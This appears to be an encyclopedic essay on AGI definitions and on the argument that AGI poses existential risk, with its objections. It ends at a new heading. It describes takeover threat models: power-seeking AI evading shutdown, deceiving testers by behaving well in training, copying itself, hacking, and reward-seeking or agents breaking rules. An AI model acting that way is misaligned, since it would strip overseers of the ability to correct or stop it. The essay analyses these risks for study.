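# Existential risk as a framing of artificial general intelligence: its origins, its evidence and its place in encyclopedias

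## What AGI, existential risk and framing mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does only one job, such as playing chess. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build it. Some of their leaders, and many researchers outside them, warn that it could lead to human extinction. Journalists, campaigners and politicians have taken up the warning, so a newcomer may well first hear of AGI as something that might kill everyone. Critics say that introducing AGI this way distorts the subject. People on both sides use "AGI", "existential risk" and "framing" loosely, which makes the debate hard to follow without clear definitions.

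As of December 2026, the prospect of AGI no longer looks remote. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports that OpenAI soon disclosed that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that AGI "has arrived", while Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

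### A disputed threshold

Huang did not define AGI when he made his announcement, and neither did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, when he said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, a scholarly association, pointed this out and added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term, said in the same month that it was too early to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). All three men were judging the same generation of systems, so at least part of their disagreement is about what counts as AGI.

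The most common kind of definition compares a machine with people across mental tasks. Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Seventeen months later the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform directed by Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, set the threshold at all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The institute's essays do not state Google's official view. The change from "most" to "all" is still large, because a system that outdoes nearly everyone at mathematics and programming but learns new skills poorly might meet the first definition and would fail the second.

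OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to do better than people, not just match them, and it judges them on work in the economy rather than on laboratory tests. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) liked that economic value can be measured, but they saw two weaknesses. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, in which case it would have the ability but create none of the value. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, as heise online noted in *OpenAI redefines its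 mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels for AGI instead of a single threshold. They grade a system by performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and by generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A general system earns a level when it reaches that level's minimum performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They then placed other people's definitions of AGI within these levels.

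| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Definitions that Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who called the chatbots of 2023 AGI |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, and several others |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | – |
| 4. Virtuoso ("Exceptional" since 2025) | 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
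| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

Well-known definitions of AGI are thus up to three levels apart on this scale. The scale's creators did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, acknowledges that a graded scale makes it harder to move the goalposts. It objects, however, that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

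Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes ranking a system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues (2023) ranked systems against adults who already have the skill being tested. Because these adults perform better at the skill than the general public, the same system could rank above the median in the 2026 scheme and below it in the 2023 one.

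Definitions vary even more outside these schemes. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one under which AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In the same article, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, denies that today's machines qualify, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. The working definition at the start of this section uses "most or all" because usage does not support a more precise definition.

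### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. It differs from AGI in its level of capability, which is separate from generality. Musser illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which were general but barely articulate. Legg places AGI and superintelligence on one scale, as The Decoder summarises in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. His "full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole human range, up to composing symphonies and devising new scientific theories. Superintelligence lies beyond both. A Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), sets a higher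 bar for superintelligence than Morris and colleagues do, requiring it to be more capable than large organisations of humans, not only individuals.

Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. The confusion matters because the dangers change with capability. Morris and colleagues expect the risks of less capable systems to come mostly from what people do with them. At the expert level, they expect economic disruption and lost jobs. In their view, most concerns about existential risk belong to the top two levels of their scale, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. The claim that AGI could end humanity is therefore much bolder if "AGI" means a machine that equals the median skilled adult than if it means a superintelligence. People who make the claim usually assume that such a machine would lead to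 superintelligence, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next.

The phrase "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in a 2002 paper as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, a catastrophe can be existential even if everyone survives it. Examples would be a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow, or a future in which AI systems hold all effective power and people have no way to take it back. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered.

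Anyone could in principle check whether humanity had gone extinct, but judging whether it had lost its "potential" depends on a view about which futures are worth having, and people differ on that. Existential risk also covers more than extinction. A researcher who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% may think that in most of those cases humans survive but lack control, so a headline reporting a 10% chance that everybody dies overstates what the researcher said.

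### Framing, and four ways to frame AGI

The relevant account of framing comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, to promote a particular definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters singled out certain foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A text can frame a subject without including all four elements.

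Entman used an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much selection can affect people's choices. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Both descriptions were true, so calling something a framing does not imply that it is false. The extinction framing could be both selective and correct.

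Applying the four functions to AGI separates framings that people tend to confuse in arguments. In the table, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity could die out or lose control of its future for good | Developers build systems more capable than people before they know how to align them | The gamble is reckless | Slow or stop development; solve alignment first |
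| Economic promise | Disease, slow science, low productivity | Human intelligence is scarce | Building AGI is good and delay is costly | Invest, build and share the gains |
| Present harms | Discrimination, fraud, surveillance, lost work | Companies deploy AI without answering for the results | The harm is unjust, and talk of AGI helps to excuse it | Hold companies to account now |
| Ordinary technology | Accidents, misuse and poor adoption | Institutions adapt slowly to new tools | AI is important but not exceptional | Regulate uses and make society more resilient |

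The economic framing treats AGI as the remedy rather than the problem. Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, used this framing in January 2025 at the announcement of the Stargate data-centre project, when he promised that superintelligence would solve problems people had never thought they could solve and called the moment "the beginning of our golden age". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote and attack him in *The Myth of AGI*. They call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private capital and public money. They argue that the hope of abundance itself contributes to the harm, and that the remedy has to begin with the companies.

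The ordinary-technology framing owes most to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades, at the pace people and organisations learned to use them. Like the present-harms framing, this one does not treat AGI as a single momentous event, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect considerable benefits from AI and direct less of their criticism at the industry's motives.

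Real texts mix these framings. OpenAI promised in its charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and a few paragraphs later worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Constantin reported that the directors of the DeepMind Institute wrote that the benefits should far outweigh any risks, and named loss of control over self-improving systems among those risks. A coder who has to assign such a text to one framing must use judgement.

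The list of four is also one of several possible choices. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with interviews with 57 AI professionals. It describes "framing contests" in which groups push their favoured frames, and counts the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up among the main debates. It also cites a study of AI news by Gilardi and colleagues that used four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI development should go faster), immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks. That scheme has no category for AI as an ordinary technology, so an article that plays down both doom and marvels would have to go into another category, which would change the totals.

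### What it would mean for extinction to "dominate"

People who complain that extinction dominates public descriptions of AGI seldom say what they would count as evidence. Entman defined a dominant meaning as the problem, cause, judgement and remedy that the most people are most likely to notice, take in and accept. By that standard, the text alone cannot show whether extinction dominates, because dominance also depends on how the audience responds. The complaint combines four separate claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

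The claim may concern the share of news coverage. Researchers test it by content analysis, in which they sort a sample of articles into fixed categories and count how many fall into each. The result depends heavily on which articles they sample, because extinction will take up a larger share of articles about AGI than of articles about AI in general, most of which deal with products, share prices or schools. Entman also warned that coders often count all messages equally. A sentence in the twentieth paragraph then counts as much as a headline.

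A second reading concerns salience, or what people recall unprompted. A survey can measure it by asking an open question, such as what comes to mind about AI, before offering any list of answers. The amount of coverage is a poor guide to salience. Entman observed that readers can remember an obscure mention that fits what they already believe and overlook a heavily stressed point that does not. Extinction by machine has long been familiar from films, and Musser begins his article on the meaning of AGI with two murderous film computers, HAL 9000 and Skynet.

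Framing may instead refer to the place of extinction in definitions and in encyclopedia leads, the opening paragraphs that summarise an article. None of the definitions of AGI quoted above mentions extinction or any other harm. Any such framing in these texts comes in the sentences after the definition, where the writer decides what a newcomer should learn next. Burnell and colleagues open with faster scientific discovery and higher productivity, but another writer could keep the same definition and open with human extinction. Adding balance later in the text does not necessarily undo that choice. Entman distinguished between scattering opposing facts through a text and making a rival interpretation equally prominent.

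The last possibility is the political agenda, meaning which problems legislators and governments take up and which remedies they will consider. Entman's case was the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, in which news reports offered two options, war soon or sanctions with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside the frame. Journalists did not regard it as news, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. In AI policy, the equivalent test is whether ministers who debate how to prevent a catastrophe still address discrimination or fraud, and whether those who debate growth will consider a proposal to stop AI development.

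## The argument that AGI could end humanity, and the objections to it

How prominent the possibility of extinction ought to be depends partly on how good the argument for it is. Several people developed that argument over about half a century, much of it long before today's chatbots existed. In outline it has six premises:

1. AI can greatly exceed human ability in nearly every domain.
2. It may do so quickly, through recursive self-improvement.
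3. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and to keep itself running.
5. Developers find it hard to give a system the goals they intend.
6. Once a system with the wrong goals is capable enough, people could not correct it or switch it off.

If all six are true, somebody could build a system that permanently takes control of the future away from people, and perhaps kills them. The system could do this without hating anyone, and without anyone intending it, simply because people compete with it for resources or threaten its plans. If AI improved slowly, so that premise 2 was false, the danger would remain, but people would have longer to notice it and respond. If premise 5 or 6 were false, this version of the argument would fail. The conclusion is only that a catastrophe could happen. Estimating how likely it is takes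 further assumptions about what companies will build and how governments will react.

### From ability to power

The case for premise 1 starts from the limits of the brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while modern computers run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on roughly 20 watts. He sees no reason to think human abilities are near any hard limit.

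The next premise is that greater ability brings greater power. People often cite chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. They also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train AGI systems.

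Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as an ordinary technology, dispute this step. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose using capability and power instead. According to a summary of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they hold that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. On that view, people can keep control of a very capable system by limiting what it can access. The methods they propose include auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

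Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids part of this objection because it barely depends on the word "intelligence". He asks whether AI will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and political or military strategy. A system that was good at those could make and use tools, as people do. But a system that could design a weapon would still need access to a factory to build it, and people decide how much access an AI system gets. The disagreement is then about whether companies and governments would keep restricting access when granting more would make the systems more useful.

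### How fast machines could improve

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument for premise 2. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

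His argument shows that improvement could continue, but not how fast. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, or harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, therefore treated the explosion as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom offered a simple model in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. He supposed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, *I*, because the system does the work itself, and that difficulty falls as 1/*I*. The growth rate is then proportional to *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*², and intelligence would become infinite after a finite time. This result depends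 largely on how difficulty changes. If difficulty stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, which gives exponential growth. If difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels out the rising effort and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that AI becomes harder to improve as it advances. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then grow to hundreds or thousands of times the intelligence of the average person, as advocates of the hypothesis usually envisage. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model, it happens within 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such projections with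 forecasts of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that the population would be infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad expects growth to slow mainly because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry made up for it with enormous increases in staff and money. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad concludes from the history of hardware that recalcitrance has been rising,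 the opposite of what Bostrom assumed.

The chip industry's history also suggests a reply to Thorstad. Progress continued because companies kept adding researchers, which he considers unsustainable, but AI systems that can do research would increase research labour without the wait for people to grow up and train. Whether the extra labour would more than offset the rising difficulty is an empirical question that cannot be settled from Good's reasoning or a record of human research. Thorstad argues that those who predict an explosion have to provide strong evidence and have not done so, but he does not try to prove that one is impossible.

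Refuting premise 2 would weaken the overall argument less than it may seem, because Carlsmith relies less than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or a very sudden leap in capability. Speed matters later in his argument, because rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures.

### Whether a machine would want power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called premise 3 the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could use that skill to cure diseases, calculate digits of pi forever or count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values.

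Many people find it hard to believe that a truly intelligent system could be indifferent to human values. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about such values, including the wrongness of killing (reported in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Bostrom answers that a system can understand a value without being moved by it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's attitude may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Carlsmith gives a simpler example. If someone programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to realise that it ought to win.

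The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Premise 1 requires a general intelligence that surpasses people at everything, which would seem to include reflecting on one's goals, whereas Premise 3 requires only skill at achieving fixed goals. If the meaning changes, the two premises cannot jointly support the conclusion. This is a good objection to loose versions of the argument, but it has less force against Carlsmith's, which lists particular tasks and does not depend on a single notion of general intelligence.

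Orthogonality is a weak thesis. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. Nor does it imply that bad goals are likely, since the methods companies use to build intelligent systems might tend to produce decent ones. If the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, but the argument still depends mostly on its later premises.

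Premise 4 is the thesis of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated it in a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, which would help it play better. Omohundro predicted that such a robot, unless very carefully designed, would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He later condensed the part about survival into one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

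Bostrom added that a system would have a reason to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But he said a system might change its goals in some cases, for example to make a promise credible to others, or because it had the goal of becoming more compassionate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea that intelligent machines would seek control. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans evolved the urge to dominate, and that machines, which did not evolve, would lack it unless somebody built it in.

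Bostrom agrees with LeCun that an artificial mind need not inherently care about food, injury, reputation or its own survival. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for the same reason. People have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of other things they want. A machine could seek survival and resources for the same kind of reason. LeCun's point therefore refutes the idea, familiar from films, that machines would crave power, but it does not answer the argument that power would be useful to them.

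The instrumental argument has its own limits, though. Bostrom applied it to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Carlsmith's version requires a system that makes and carries out plans, and that accurately models what it would gain from having power over people. A program that answers one question and stops has little reason to acquire resources for later use. Even a planning system that has a reason to seize resources may have stronger reasons not to, such as the risk of getting caught. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that developers could counteract them if they knew how.

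### Instilling the right goals

Developers could fail at this in two ways. The first is to specify the wrong goal, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the register directly instead of playing chess.

The second kind of failure comes from how machine learning works. As Carlsmith describes it, developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. A system might score well because it aims at what its developers wanted, at the score itself, or at something else that happened to go with a high score in training. Systems with these different aims could behave identically until circumstances change. *A Review of the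 Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, adds that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This would make the problem worse, because such a system could behave well in tests and badly in use.

Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that premise 5 may turn out to be false. Training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might remove most of the tendency to seek it. Deception requires a fairly specific kind of system, one that cares about being put into use, benefits from it and evades people looking for exactly this behaviour. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons not to release a product they do not trust. He worries more about a system so useful or profitable that somebody releases it despite the doubts.

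Some critics conclude from such cases that people are the real danger. Swoboda and colleagues used researchers' comments in the press to reconstruct this view as the "argument from human frailty". In this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, misplaced trust in a product or malice. Reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and societies have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving AGI or superintelligence.

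Swoboda and colleagues accept that many AI risks run through human weakness, but they reject the frailty argument's conclusion. Working out which failings matter most may itself require studying the extreme scenarios. Researchers working separately might also each act sensibly and together create something dangerous. A defender of the argument could call their lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every harm from any technology would count as human frailty, and the premise would become trivial. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. The frailty argument also does not refute the six premises, since a developer who fails to align a system is an example of human frailty. It is better understood as a claim about where to spend money than as a reason to think that the danger is unreal.

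### Correcting or stopping a dangerous system

The sixth premise is the one critics most often answer with common sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, and so would want to preserve them until the whole economy was automated. That is a long way off, and people could stop at many points before then.

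Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and divide the checkpoints according to whether a superintelligence already exists. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, gain access to weapons by hacking, and spread copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think stopping earlier is more promising, but only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and all the competing developers then hold back. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023.

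Their point about competition is stronger than their point about the later checkpoints. They define a superintelligence as able to plan and persuade, then infer that it would get around each obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that inference, so the argument will persuade only people who already think that enough capability brings power. They also leave out systems that are better than people at many things but still can't keep running without them. If AI develops gradually, such systems would come first, and people would gain experience controlling them.

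LeCun expects that experience to be enough. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It identified three premises in LeCun's interview: attackers and defenders have always taken turns getting ahead, breakthroughs spread too quickly for anybody to keep a decisive lead, and personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block unwanted email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that this experience does not carry over, because people can repair the damage after a security breach but not after an extinction. He compared permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.

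Yampolskiy's standard is very demanding, since societies accept many technologies without a permanent guarantee. Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He expects "warning shots", smaller failures in which AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure before people contain them. These could lead to recalls, laws and even international bans. People have shown restraint before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and scientists do not clone humans. But Carlsmith sees several ways correction could fail. Capabilities might advance too quickly for people to learn from the failures. Safer methods might cost more, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk.

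### Carlsmith's six-step estimate

In 2021 Carlsmith turned his version of the argument into a probability calculation with six steps. The steps overlap with the premises above, but they leave out orthogonality and rapid self-improvement, and add what developers will have incentives to build and how much damage will follow. All concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true. The systems in question are good at tasks that bring power, can make plans, and understand what power would do for them.

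| Step, given the ones before it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
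| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities together gives about 5%. He gave reasons to doubt each step. Collections of specialised tools might do most jobs as well as planning systems, which would weaken the incentives to build them. Early failures might lead people to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars. Even damage on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be very far from humans losing control.

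Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives just under 2%. Doubling only the third, on the difficulty of alignment, gives about 10%, and doubling the fifth as well gives 21%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

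In this calculation, progress in AI has only a limited effect on the risk by itself. If the first step is now certain and nothing else changes, the result rises only to about 8%. Making the incentives certain as well brings it to about 10%. The result then depends on alignment and on how people respond to failures. But the steps affect each other. Carlsmith gave alignment better odds partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and people who think that powerful systems will arrive decades sooner have less reason for that optimism.

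Some readers thought the method lowered the estimate, because people rarely assign a probability near 100% to any step, so each extra step tends to reduce the product. A forum post, *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that Carlsmith had listed everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and that asking what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety might give a higher estimate of the risk. A commenter in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought a 5% estimate seemed overconfident, since it means 95% confidence that no such disaster will occur by 2070.

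Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He said his figure was a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He doubted that this removed the bias, because he was by then used to his original numbers. He also worried about a bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discussed these questions with were friends and colleagues who already took the danger seriously.

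In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He set no end date for this later estimate and did not tie it to the six steps, so it is not a direct update of the 5%. His calculation is mainly useful for finding the step on which two people disagree. It is close to worthless as a measurement of the risk, and Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

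### Routes without a sudden takeover

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that humanity could also lose control without any machine seizing it, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies serve people because people earn and spend money. If AI did most of the work, those pressures would weaken. After some decades, people might still have their formal rights but no longer be able to influence the institutions around them. This route requires capable, cheap AI but not a single system with a secret plan, so showing that AI systems do not want power would not rule it out.

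The argument from misuse relies on even fewer of the six premises, because a person supplies the harmful goal. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might help someone design a more lethal or more contagious pathogen. Language models could give untrained people expert guidance, and gene synthesis is getting cheaper.

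Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that this is not really a risk from AI. He breaks risk down into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it and their vulnerability. The hazard is a virus in the misuse scenario and nuclear weapons in others. He argues that if somebody can make such a virus with AI, somebody will eventually make it without AI. He therefore thinks the sensible response is to invest in epidemiology, public health and disarmament, fields in which AI researchers have no special authority.

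Benthall is right that the feasibility of an extinction-level virus is a question for biologists. But delaying such a virus can help a great deal if vaccines and monitoring improve in the meantime, and it matters how many people can make a weapon as well as when the first is made. He also concedes that his objection does not cover AI that does something people could never have done, or that dominates humanity for its own ends. To address the risk of domination, he wants social scientists to study how resilient societies are.

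Estimates of how the risk divides among these routes are guesses. The forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* put the total chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, and assigned half of that to cases in which people do not lose control of the AI. If that is roughly right, a description of the danger that covers only loss of control omits a large part of it.

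### Which premises recent evidence bears on

Most of these arguments were made before AI systems could write working software or do research. The evidence since then, especially from 2025 and 2026, is much more relevant to some of the premises than to others.

The evidence supports premise 1 more than the other premises. GPT-6 Astra's results in research-level mathematics make it hard to argue that machines cannot exceed people at demanding intellectual work. However, mathematics has answers that others can check, and skill at persuasion and military strategy, which matters more for gaining power, is harder to test.

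Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research bear on premise 2 because they give a first estimate of the returns that interested Yudkowsky. A large acceleration would weaken Thorstad's claim that recent history points only to diminishing returns, but it would not provide the main evidence he asks for, which is that rapid growth would last while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth can continue for a long time and still slow, as population growth did after looking explosive for decades.

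Experiments on reward-seeking bear on premise 5. They test whether training leads a model to pursue high marks from its grader instead of what its developers wanted, which is one of the failures Carlsmith feared. Finding this in a model confirms that good behaviour in training can have the wrong cause. Seeking high marks is still far from seeking to control the world, and premise 4 is needed to connect the two. Cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions are stronger evidence for that premise, at least when the agents take a forbidden step because it is useful for their task. If they break a rule through a misunderstanding, the case is little evidence of instrumental goals. When people discover and stop such behaviour, that is also evidence that they can still correct today's systems.

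Evidence from existing models barely affects two of the premises. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible in principle, so no survey of existing models could refute it, and one badly behaved model adds little support. Premise 6 concerns systems far more capable than the people supervising them. Success in controlling weaker systems is encouraging, but the kind of system Carlsmith describes, which behaves well until it can overcome human control, would pass the same tests.

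This helps explain why people who have seen the same results still disagree. Koçak and colleagues took optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from the podcast interviews, compared them in 9,182 pairs, and judged 82% of the pairs contradictory. The contradictions came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely from claims about the present. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on what current AI can do, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

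## How the goal of AGI and the warning about it arose together

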